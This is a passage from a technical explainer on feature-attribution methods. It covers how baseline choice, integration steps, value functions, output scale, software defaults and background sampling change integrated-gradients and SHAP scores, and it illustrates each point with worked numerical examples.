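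Tan's test replaces pixels with the values of the maximum-entropy baseline and measures how much less certain the network becomes, so a higher score is better. The first two networks in the table classify handwritten digits, and the third classifies small colour photographs.

| Baseline | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.250 | 0.504 | 0.381 |
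| White | 0.188 | 0.446 | 0.396 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Blurred | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Maximum distance | 0.131 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| Average of training data | 0.274 | 0.503 | 0.382 |
| Uniform noise | 0.210 | 0.471 | 0.447 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, same value for all pixels | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, pixels free to differ | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
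| Random map, for comparison | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

A different baseline comes first for each network. On ResNet18, most baselines score only about 0.06 more than a random map.

In all three studies, a baseline did well when the test replaced pixels in the same way. This held for blurring, noise and, on two of the three networks, maximum entropy. We should expect this because a test that replaces pixels with baseline values measures, step by step, the same difference in output that the attributions divide up. Matching doesn't explain everything, since uniform noise also did well when Sturmfels and colleagues replaced pixels with average or blurred ones. Even so, these scores can't show which baseline is best in general.

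Tests with known answers avoid the problem. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) report in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that Arras and colleagues tested baselines on their own computer-generated scenes and got better results with average-colour baselines than with zero.

### Matching the baseline to the question

Another view is that no baseline is best, because each suits a different question. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) make this case with climate data in *Carefully choose the baseline*. They trained a small neural network on 70 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100. The network uses a map of one year's temperatures to estimate that year's global mean temperature, averaged over all the simulations. The averaging removes most natural year-to-year variation. For a simulated map of 2022, the network estimated 15.4 °C, and they explained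 this estimate using four baselines.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Sum of attributions | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | About 0 °C | 15.4 | Most of the zone between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
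| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The first row explains why the Earth is above freezing, which is mainly because of heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. The second explains why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century. The Himalayas matter a great deal in the second comparison but not in the first. A climate scientist who wanted to study global warming but left the baseline at zero would get a correct attribution for the wrong comparison.

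Mamalakis and colleagues also ran Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values in neural networks. With the same baseline, its maps were almost identical to those of integrated gradients, so changing the baseline affected the maps more than switching between the two methods. The researchers attribute the agreement between methods to their simple network and nearly linear task, so it may not hold for larger models. Their results also come from a single prediction.

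Some methods have a built-in baseline that the user can't choose. Multiplying the gradient by the input, for example, implies a baseline of zero, as does layer-wise relevance propagation in its usual form. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) therefore evaluate these methods separately from those where the user picks the baseline. They trained a network to forecast a chaotic system with known equations, then used the equations to calculate the correct attributions of each kind. They conclude that the different kinds address different questions, and that the network's attributions can differ most from those calculated from the equations where its forecasts are best.

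The argument for matching the baseline to the question is strong when the question contains a comparison, such as "why was 2022 warmer than 1850–1880?", but it is less useful for a question like "why did the network call this a dog?" Mamalakis and colleagues think a single signal-free baseline should be enough in classification, because the other classes provide the comparison. However, black and noise images both count as signal-free, and they give different maps.

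Asking a more specific question can also help with choosing a baseline. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) build baselines by removing one concept, such as a colour, from a network's internal representation of an image. The attribution then measures how much that concept contributed to the prediction.

### A baseline on the decision boundary

Morasso and colleagues propose a general rule for classifiers with two classes. The baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5. It should also resemble the training data, since networks behave unreliably far from it. Finally, it should be the closest such point to the input, so that the line between them doesn't cross the boundary again and pick up gradients from an unrelated part of it.

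Their algorithm finds boundary points by moving from an example towards random members of whichever class currently has the lower probability, in steps that shrink as the probability approaches 0.5. They tried it on synthetic data, including 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features mattered. Using the closest boundary point as the baseline gave only positive attributions, while more distant baselines gave both positive and negative ones. They take this as evidence that the closest point is more reliable.

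But the positive signs are largely a result of the geometry. The shortest line from the boundary to an input follows the gradient at the boundary, so each feature's change along that line has the same sign as its slope at the boundary, and their product can't be negative. Suppose a model has the logit 3x₁ − x₂ and the input is (2, 1), which gives a logit of 5. The closest boundary point is (0.5, 1.5), which gives attributions of (4.5, 0.5). The point (0, 0) is also on the boundary and gives (6, −1). So x₂ counts against the prediction when the baseline is zero, but in favour of it when the baseline is the closest point, because x₂ is lower at the input than at that point. Both attributions are correct, but a baseline that can't produce a negative score is a poor choice for someone who wants to know what counted against a prediction.

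The rule suits the question "what separates this case from the nearest borderline case?", which someone turned down for a loan might ask. But each input gets its own baseline, so two applicants' scores aren't directly comparable.

### Baselines for text

A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients produces a score for each number, and the token's score is their sum. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. No word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so all zeros would correspond to a completely unimportant word. For a translation model, they set every embedding to zero except those of the markers at the start and end of the sentence.

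Two alternative baselines use real tokens. The padding token fills out short texts to a standard length, and models usually learn or are instructed to ignore it. The mask token stands for a hidden word in models that learn by filling in blanks. Padding therefore comes closer to representing no word, while the mask comes closer to representing an unknown word. Choosing one instead of the other can reverse a score. Suppose a word has the embedding (3, 1) and the model's slopes are 1 and 2 everywhere.

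| Baseline | Embedding | Word's score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 3·1 + 1·2 = 5 |
| Padding | (1, 0) | 2·1 + 1·2 = 4 |
| Mask | (2, 2) | 1·1 − 1·2 = −1 |

In some models the padding embedding is itself all zeros, and the first two baselines are the same.

### Steps, integration rule and path

To approximate the integral, Sundararajan and colleagues average the slopes at m equally spaced points, the last of which is the input itself. For f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), this makes each attribution 1 + 1/m instead of 1. The sum is 5% too high with 20 steps and 2% too high with 50. If the program uses the midpoint of each step, the attributions in this example are exact with a single step. With one step and the original rule, the result is the gradient times the distance from the baseline, here (2, 2), so using too few steps can bring a program's results closer to those of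 a different method.

Networks whose output curves more sharply between the baseline and the input need more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for the translation model. Sturmfels and colleagues studied an image network whose output rose steeply near the baseline and then flattened, so most of the evenly spaced points contributed little.

Checking that the scores add up catches many but not all of these errors. For f = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the correct attributions are (1, −1), but a single step gives (2, −2). Both pairs add up to 0, as completeness requires, so the check passes even though the single-step scores are twice what they should be.

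The attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), the straight line from zero gives (1, 0), because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line. Baseline Shapley values, which add the features one at a time and average over both orders, give (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these results over the other seems somewhat subjective.

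Other researchers have changed the path to reduce noise in the maps. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) changes it to follow known causal relationships among the features. Suppose a regulator gene switches on a target gene, and a model's output depends only on the target. Ordinary integrated gradients gives the regulator a score of zero, while the causal version credits it for its effect through the target. The causal score is useful to a biologist looking for causes but misleading to an engineer who wants to know which features the model uses.

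### With or without the input multiplier

Some programs leave out the multiplication by distance and return only the average slopes. Following Ancona and colleagues, people call the version with the multiplier "global" and the one without it "local". The table near the start of this section shows both for f = x₁·x₂. From the baseline (0, 1), the global scores are (2, 0) and the local scores are (1, 1).

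Without the multiplier, a black pixel can score above zero even when the baseline is black. But the scores no longer satisfy completeness, since the local scores for the three baselines add up to 1.5, 2 and 2.5, although the output rises by 2 each time. Local and global scores can also differ in sign. Morasso and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people by the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in the disease. If a patient's volume is below the baseline and the slope for "Alzheimer's" is negative, the global score is positive because the small volume raised the output, while the local score is negative because a larger volume would lower it. Morasso and colleagues recommend looking at the distance and the average slope separately.

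The multiplier also carries the outline of the input into the map, which affects the randomization tests discussed in later sections.

### A missing factor of two

The notation leaves room for error. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the integrated gradients attributions for a linear model, f(x) = w·x, as (x − x′)·w/2, multiplied feature by feature. Completeness requires (x − x′)·w. For f = 3a + b at the earlier input (2, 10) with a baseline of zero, the correct scores are (6, 10), but the paper's formula gives (3, 5), which add up to 8 instead of 16.

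The integral should use the slope of f at the point x′ + α(x − x′), with respect to the coordinates of that point. For a linear model this slope is w everywhere, so its average is w. Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly differentiate, in effect, with respect to the endpoint x. When the endpoint moves by one unit, the point on the line moves by only α units, so the slope becomes α·w. The average of α between 0 and 1 is ½, so the average slope becomes w/2.

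In a linear model, this halves every score but doesn't change the ranking, and the paper's conclusions don't depend on it. In a nonlinear model, a program with the same mistake would give too little weight to slopes near the baseline. Take f = min(x₁, 1) + max(x₂ − 1, 0) at (2, 2), with a baseline of zero. Each feature raises the output by 1, x₁ over the first half of the line from the baseline and x₂ over the second. The correct attributions are (1, 1), but the program would give (0.25, 0.75).

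Sturmfels and colleagues make a similar slip in their formula for expected gradients when the baseline is the input plus noise. The input minus the baseline is then minus the noise, but their formula has plus, which reverses the sign of every score. Neither slip would show in a typical saliency map, because rescaling removes a factor of two and taking absolute values removes a reversed sign. Checking completeness on the raw scores would reveal both.

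## SHAP: what it means for a feature to be absent

Integrated gradients move all the features from the baseline to the input together, whereas SHAP adds them one at a time. SHAP therefore needs a value function to supply the model's output when some features are absent, and people use the name "SHAP" for methods with at least four different value functions.

### The Shapley formula and its uniqueness theorem

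Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 for games in which players cooperate and share a payoff. In model explanation the features are the players and the output is the payoff. With n features, and v(S) for the value function when S is the set of known features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is the feature's marginal contribution to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Two features have only two orders, so with ∅ for the empty set the formula becomes:

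φ₁ = ½ · (v({1}) − v(∅)) + ½ · (v({1,2}) − v({2}))

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties. The first is completeness, which here means that the scores add up to the value of the full set minus that of the empty set. The second is that interchangeable players get equal scores, and the third is that a player who never contributes gets zero. The fourth is that when two games are added together, each player's score is the sum of that player's scores in the two games.

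People often cite this theorem as a reason to use SHAP. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) objects that the theorem takes a value function as given and doesn't show how to get one from a model. Each value function has a unique set of scores, and those sets can be very different.

The properties also hold for v but not necessarily for the model. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is independently 1 or 2, and x₁ is 2 in 10% of the data while x₂ is 2 in 90%. If v replaces absent features with their averages, 1.1 and 1.9, the scores at (2, 2) are 0.9 and 0.1. Although the features are interchangeable in f and have the same value, they aren't interchangeable in v, because 2 is less common for x₁.

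### Four value functions

The main versions of SHAP give different attributions even for a very simple model. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, in data where x₂ always equals x₁ and x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1, 1).

With a single baseline x′, the program gives each absent feature its baseline value. Sundararajan and Najmi call the result Baseline Shapley:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)

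The marginal version, also called interventional, replaces the absent features with values from a row z of a data set and averages the outputs over many rows:

v(S) = average over z of f(x_S, z_rest)

The conditional version averages the output only over cases that match the input on the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The path-dependent version, the original form of the TreeSHAP algorithm, works only for decision trees. It starts at the top of the tree. If a split uses a known feature, it follows the branch that the input would take. If the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights each result by the share of training rows that went that way.

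| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Path-dependent, tree with one split on x₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0) |

The marginal and conditional versions differ only in v({2}), the output when x₂ = 1 is known and x₁ isn't. The marginal version still draws x₁ from all the data, which gives 0.5. The conditional version uses the fact that x₁ must also be 1.

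The path-dependent scores match the marginal ones here, but only for this tree. Suppose another tree splits first on x₂ and then on x₁ in both branches, so it still outputs x₁ everywhere. When only x₂ = 1 is known, the program takes the branch for x₂ = 1. All the training rows in that branch have x₁ = 1, so v({2}) is 1 and the scores are (0.25, 0.25), as in the conditional version. A training algorithm is unlikely to grow this tree, because two of its leaves contain no data, but a more realistic example follows.

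The name "SHAP" is used for different versions of the method, and one of those versions has more than one name. Sundararajan and Najmi report that Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional expectations. But Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues note in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) that the best-known SHAP programs typically compute the marginal version. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues use "SHAP" for the marginal version alone in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2025). The marginal version is also called "random baseline Shapley", and its value function is also called the "partial dependence function".

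"Marginal" also leaves open whether a program takes all the absent features from the same data row or draws each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods for f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), using the same data as above. Taking them from the same row gives an average output of 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features, so each scores 0.25. Drawing them separately also produces the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which lowers the average output to 0.25 and raises each feature's score to 0.375.

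The marginal and conditional versions agree if the features are independent of one another, which is seldom true of real data. For a linear model, the marginal version agrees with Baseline Shapley with the average input as the baseline.

### Credit for features the model never uses

In the conditional version above, x₂ gets half the credit although the model ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi show that such credit can be large. In their example, the model is f = x₂², and the data are split evenly between the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), except for a very rare row (5, 5). At (5, 5) the output is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Knowing either feature is enough to identify the rare row, so each scores about 11.25, even though the model ignores x₁. Someone checking whether a lender's model ignores a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

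The same thing happened with a linear model trained on real data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version gave nonzero scores to the other seven as well, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

Conditional scores can also move in the opposite direction to the model's output. In another of their examples, f = 100x₁ + x₂ and the data consist of three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The score of x₂ is 16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1), so raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 but lowers the feature's score by 24. This happens because x₂ is 0 only when x₁ is 1, so learning that x₂ = 0 raises the expected output from 67.3 to 100. The score is reasonable as a description of what x₂ predicts but wrong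 as a description of what x₂ does in the formula. The marginal score rises by 1 with the output, from −0.67 to 0.33.

"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" estimates conditional expectations by averaging over the training rows that exactly match the input on the known features. Some of its criticism applies to this estimate and not to the definition. If every patient has a unique value for every measurement, knowing any one feature leaves only that patient's own row. The first feature revealed then gets all the credit, and because Shapley values average over every order, all features get equal scores. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise was enough to cause this, even for features as different as body mass index and sex. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but the scores changed depending on whether "nearby" meant within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations.

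They also argue that conditional scores for two models don't add up to the scores for the models' sum. But their example compares scores computed with different lists of features. For f = x₂², they leave x₁ off the list, and x₂ scores 22.5. When both features are on the list, x₂ scores 11.25 for f = x₂², 2 for f = x₁ and 13.25 for their sum, so the scores do add up. The example instead shows a different problem, that adding a column the model ignores can halve another feature's score.

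### A uniqueness theorem for Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley and prove that it is the only method of scoring features from a model, an input and a baseline that meets a certain set of conditions. Besides conditions like Shapley's, the set requires that changing a feature's units or zero point doesn't change its score, provided the baseline changes too. It also includes demand monotonicity, which means that if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, raising that feature's value in the input must never lower its score.

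The theorem doesn't settle which method to use, because the same paper proves a similar theorem for integrated gradients, with proportionality in place of demand monotonicity. Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the features' sum and the baseline is zero. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives (180, 36), which has the same 5-to-1 ratio as the input, while baseline Shapley gives (170, 46). A user choosing between the methods by axiom would have to decide whether demand monotonicity or proportionality matters more.

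Their other comparison of the methods contains an error. They give Baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (5, 1) with a baseline of zero. By their own definition, both scores are ½, as at (1, 3) in the previous section, because the output stays at 0 until both features are present.

A baseline does let the user leave some features out of the comparison. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan may want to know only about things they can change. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age and other fixed characteristics, so that those features score zero. But someone has to choose the baseline, which raises all the difficulties described in the previous section. When no single baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over many, which is the marginal version.

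### True to the model or true to the data

Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum make a causal argument for the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2020). The only causes of a model's output are the numbers fed into it. Setting x₂ to 1 in the program doesn't change x₁, even if the two always occur together in the world. So the other inputs should keep their usual distribution when x₂ is fixed, as they do in the marginal version. The conditional version mixes the effect of x₂ on the output with the information x₂ gives about x₁. Liu and colleagues tend to agree, and also find the marginal version easier to interpret.

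The main objection to the marginal version is that it runs the model on inputs that may never occur. In the example with f = x₁, it uses the model's output at (1, 0), although x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The four models in this table give the same outputs on all the data.

| Model | Marginal scores at (1, 1) | Conditional scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x₂ | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
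| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x₁ + 100·(x₁ − x₂) | (50.5, −50) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Training can't distinguish between these models, because they make the same predictions on every possible training row. The marginal scores in the last row describe the formula correctly, but they come entirely from a region with no training data. The conditional scores avoid this region, but they are the same for a model that uses x₁ as for one that uses x₂.

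*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Hugh Chen and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the application, according to Zhou, Chen and Hu's *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022). The marginal version describes the behaviour of a particular model, while the conditional version takes account of how the features vary together. An engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor fails needs the marginal version, because a failed sensor changes one input and leaves the others alone. A biologist may prefer the conditional version if they care less about which of two genes with matching activity the model used than about what either one reveals about a disease.

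Neither version is enough by itself for a fairness audit. If x₂ is a protected characteristic and the model uses only x₁, the marginal version gives x₂ a score of zero, even when x₁ is a perfect stand-in for it. Zhou and colleagues cite Christopher Frye and colleagues for the objection that marginal scores can hide this kind of dependence. The conditional version detects it here, but not always. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x₁ is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability and x₂ is its square. For a linear model that uses only x₁, both versions give x₂ a score of zero at every input. Yet the output still depends on x₂, because it lies further from its average when x₂ is 4 than when x₂ is 1. The conditional score misses this because knowing x₂ changes only the spread of the output, not its expected value.

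The marginal version is also easier to compute. It requires only running the model on mixed inputs, while the conditional version needs an estimate of how every set of features relates to the rest. For decision trees with data from a finite table, Marzouk and colleagues prove that marginal scores can be computed in a manageable (polynomial) amount of time, while conditional scores are NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases. Programs that offer conditional scores therefore add assumptions. For example, SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* describes an option for linear models that assumes the features follow a multivariate Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

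### Two trees with the same outputs and different scores

The marginal and conditional versions satisfy implementation invariance, because they depend only on the model's outputs and the data. The path-dependent version also depends on the order of the splits. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) proves this with two trees that compute the same function of two features.

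| | x₁ negative | x₁ positive |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ positive | Output 1 (27% of the data) | Output 2 (39%) |
| x₂ negative | Output 2.03 (33%) | Output 2.03 (1%) |

One tree splits on x₂ first, and the other on x₁. For an input in the top left cell, the scores are:

| Calculation | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, x₂ split first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, x₁ split first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
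| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The attributions in every row sum to −0.740, which is the output (1) minus the average output (1.740), so a completeness check would not reveal the problem. But the two trees rank the features in opposite orders for 27% of the data.

This happens because the path-dependent rule treats the two features differently. Suppose only x₂ is known. In the tree that splits on x₂ first, the program follows the branch for positive x₂ and averages over the rows there. This gives 1.59, the average output among cases with a positive x₂, as in the conditional version. The other tree splits on x₁ first. Because x₁ is absent, the program weights the branches by their shares of all the data, 60% and 40%, which gives 1.4, as in the marginal version. In both trees, the rule treats the top feature as the conditional version does and the feature below it as the marginal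 version does.

Both trees are relevant even though training produces only one, because a small change in the data could change which one the algorithm grows. Training algorithms pick the split that best separates the outputs, and Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two possible first splits are almost equally good. The variance that remains is about 0.160 after one split and 0.158 after the other.

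Liu and colleagues later found an example in which a feature's score changes sign depending on which feature the tree splits on first. The output is 10 if both features are low (20% of the data) or both are high (60%), and −5 if only one is high (10% for each combination). For an input with two low values, x₁'s path-dependent score is 4.25 in the tree that splits on x₁ first and −1.25 in the tree that splits on x₂ first. Its marginal score is 1.5 in both trees. They also prove that path-dependent scores, used as estimates of the marginal ones, can stay wrong however much data the program has.

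These examples use single small trees, but people mostly use TreeSHAP on ensembles, where some of the differences might average out. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the path-dependent and marginal rules on 96 real data sets. They trained an ensemble on each, split its predictions into parts due to single features and to combinations of features, and measured the importance of the largest parts under both rules. In 33 of the data sets, the importance of at least one of these parts differed by more than 30%. In census data on who earns more than $50,000 a year, being a husband and of prime working age had a slightly positive combined effect under the marginal rule but none under the path-dependent rule.

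### Log-odds, probability or decision

Even with a fixed value function, the scores depend on which output the program explains. A two-class classifier can output a probability p, its log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), or a final decision such as "accept". The log-odds are the difference between the two logits, so the choice of output is much the same as in gradient saliency.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, study a model whose log-odds are a constant plus x₁ + x₂. The features are independent, so the marginal and conditional versions agree, and any difference in scores comes from which output is explained. Because both features average zero, each feature's score for the log-odds is its value. Its score for the probability or the decision also depends on the other feature and on how much both features vary.

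In one of their examples, a bank accepts an application when the log-odds are at least 0, the constant is 0, and both features are 0.1 for a particular applicant. The first feature varies a lot between applicants and the second very little. With standard deviations of 2 and 0.05, their formulas give:

| Output explained | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability | 0.030 | 0.020 |
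| Decision (1 = accept) | 0.48 | 0.02 |

If we know only that x₁ is 0.1, the application will almost certainly succeed, because x₂ rarely varies enough to change the result. If we know only that x₂ is 0.1, the chance of success is still close to 50%. The first feature therefore gets nearly all the credit for the decision, though the two contribute equally to the log-odds.

The sign can change too. Suppose the constant is 1, the standard deviations are 2 and 1, and an applicant is average on both features. Both log-odds scores are zero, but the probability scores are about 0.07 and 0.02. When the average log-odds are positive, uncertainty about the features lowers the expected probability towards one half, so learning that a feature is average raises it. If x₁ is slightly below average, its score is negative for the log-odds but still positive for the probability.

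To see how often this happens, Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases with these settings.

| Outputs compared | Different sign | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 10.71% | 5.53% |
| Probability and decision | 16.81% | 5.24% |
| Log-odds and decision | 23.94% | 10.77% |

The log-odds and probability scores almost always agree when the features vary little, because the probability curve is then nearly straight over the range of the data. When the features vary a lot, most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and the probability scores match the decision scores instead.

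Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output the user acts on, which is the decision if the bank accepts or rejects people and the probability if it wants to estimate its losses. That is sensible, but the scores for a decision jump at the cut-off, so two almost identical applicants on either side of it can receive very different explanations.

### Defaults in the software

In the shap library for Python, the class for tree models is called TreeExplainer. According to the SHAP documentation, its default setting for absent features has been "auto" since version 0.47. If the user supplies background data, the program computes the marginal version, and otherwise it uses the path-dependent one. Adding or leaving out one argument therefore changes the value function, and with it the meaning of the scores. (The marginal scores also depend on which rows the user supplies, as the next section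 explains.)

The default output is "raw", whose meaning depends on the model. It means log-odds for a classifier from the XGBoost library but probabilities for a random forest from scikit-learn, so the two models' default SHAP values are on different scales. An XGBoost user can switch to probabilities, but only with the marginal version, and so may have to change the value function as well.

TreeExplainer also has an "approximate" option, which is off by default. It uses only one order of the features instead of all of them and, according to the documentation, gives too much weight to splits low in the tree.

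The library's other classes have their own rules for absent features. KernelExplainer, which works with any model, replaces them with values from the background data. According to the SHAP documentation, if the background is all zeros, an absent feature is approximated by zero. The result is then Baseline Shapley. For linear models, LinearExplainer can ignore correlations between features or account for them. The current SHAP documentation lists the default for this option as "None", while a community copy lists it as "interventional", the marginal version.

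Other libraries use the same names with different defaults. shapiq's own TreeExplainer is path-dependent unless the user selects the "interventional" mode. In Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module*, the "probability" option returns log-odds scores approximately rescaled to probabilities. If the rescaling multiplies all the scores for a prediction by the same positive number, it preserves their signs and ranking. In Kumar and Chandran's simulation, the signs and ranking of log-odds scores often differed from those of scores computed for the probability.

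## SHAP: the background sample and the random seed

Two people can run the marginal version of SHAP on the same model and input and get different scores, because most programs sample randomly in two places. They sample data rows to fill in absent features (the background sample), and they sample coalitions, the sets of features treated as known, because there are usually too many to evaluate them all.

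### A ranking that depends on the draw

For the model f = x₁ + x₂, a feature's marginal score is its value minus its average over the background rows. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the background is the whole population, both averages are 0, so the scores at the input (0.50, 0.45) are 0.50 and 0.45.

With 100 randomly drawn rows, each feature's average typically differs from zero by 1/√100 = 0.1, twice the gap between the two scores. If the averages are 0.08 for x₁ and −0.03 for x₂, the scores are 0.42 and 0.48, and x₂ ranks first. A completeness check would not reveal the error, because the scores add up to 0.90, the output of 0.95 minus the average output of 0.05 over the drawn rows.

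The error in the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.1·√2 ≈ 0.141. With Z for a standard normal variable:

P(wrong order) = P(Z > 0.05/0.141) ≈ 0.36

So with 100 rows, the order is wrong in about 36% of draws, and two analysts who each draw their own sample disagree about it 46% of the time. The order is wrong in 13% of draws with 1,000 rows and in about 0.02% with 10,000.

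The error is also the same for every input explained with the same background rows, so averaging over thousands of predictions doesn't remove it. If the rows' average for x₁ is 0.08 too high, every input's score for x₁ is 0.08 too low.

### Sampling coalitions

Kernel SHAP finds the scores by regression. It looks for scores whose sum over each coalition S comes as close as possible to v(S) − v(∅), and it requires the scores of all n features to add up to the full difference in output. Each squared error has the weight:

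w(S) = (n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|))

Here C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. If the regression includes every coalition, it gives the exact Shapley values. The weights are largest for coalitions with only one feature present or only one absent, so programs usually evaluate those first and sample from the rest.

Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, work through a case with 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions. Thirty coalitions have exactly one feature present or exactly one absent, 210 have two, and 910 have three. The shap library runs all 240 in the first two groups, then draws 960 at random from the remaining 32,526, although it could have run all 910 in the third group. Kelodjou and colleagues also explained one prediction about dry beans three times with identical settings, keeping four features each time, and the runs did not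 keep the same four.

They propose filling the groups in order. If the budget runs out exactly at the end of a group, every run gives the same scores, but those scores can still be wrong. When the budget covers only the first group, a feature's score is the average of its marginal contributions when added first and when added last, plus an equal share of the difference between the required total and the sum of those averages. For f = x₁·x₂·x₃ with an unused fourth feature, at (1, 1, 1, 1) and with a baseline of zero, this gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.375, −0.125), while the exact values are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). On real data, the first-group scores were close to the exact ones for models of Boston house prices, but not for a random forest trained on credit-card defaults. For the random forest, the average R² was 0.02, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than giving every feature the same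 score.

Permutation SHAP instead draws random orders and adds the features one at a time. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that running a single order forwards and then backwards gives exact scores if the value function combines no more than two features at a time. With three features multiplied together, as above, one forward and backward run gives (½, 0, ½, 0). They also show that Kernel SHAP's sampling error halves when the number of sampled coalitions quadruples. If the value function is linear, there is no sampling error once the sample contains enough different coalitions, so the 36% in the example above comes entirely from the background.

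### Defaults and seeds

Programs called "Kernel SHAP" have very different defaults. Captum's *KernelShap* samples 25 coalitions according to its function signature, though the text below it lists 50. It replaces absent features with zero, so it has no background sample to vary. According to the SHAP documentation, the shap library's KernelExplainer runs 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature, and leaves the background to the user. The R package kernelshap uses every coalition for up to eight features. If the user supplies no background, it draws 200 rows from the data being explained, according to its changelog (ModelOriented, 2025).

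A user may also get a smaller background than they asked for. In the shap library, the Independent class, which fills in absent features in tables, uses at most 100 rows unless the user raises the limit, so someone who passes it 5,000 rows gets a random 100 of them. The library's sampling function has a default seed of 0, according to the SHAP documentation, so repeated runs on the same data pick the same rows and agree because they share the same sampling error.

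Setting a seed does not always make SHAP results repeatable. KernelExplainer has a parameter described as a "seed for reproducibility", but *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is ineffective when the program samples coalitions, so the draws can still differ between runs with the same seed. In the R package, setting the seed did not fix the choice of background rows until ModelOriented corrected the fault in September 2025.

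Standard errors can mislead in a similar way. The R package reports them for sampled coalitions, but they leave out the error from sampling the background. Until version 0.8.0, the package reported standard errors of zero whenever it used every coalition, even if the background was a random sample.

### Five explanations of the same prediction

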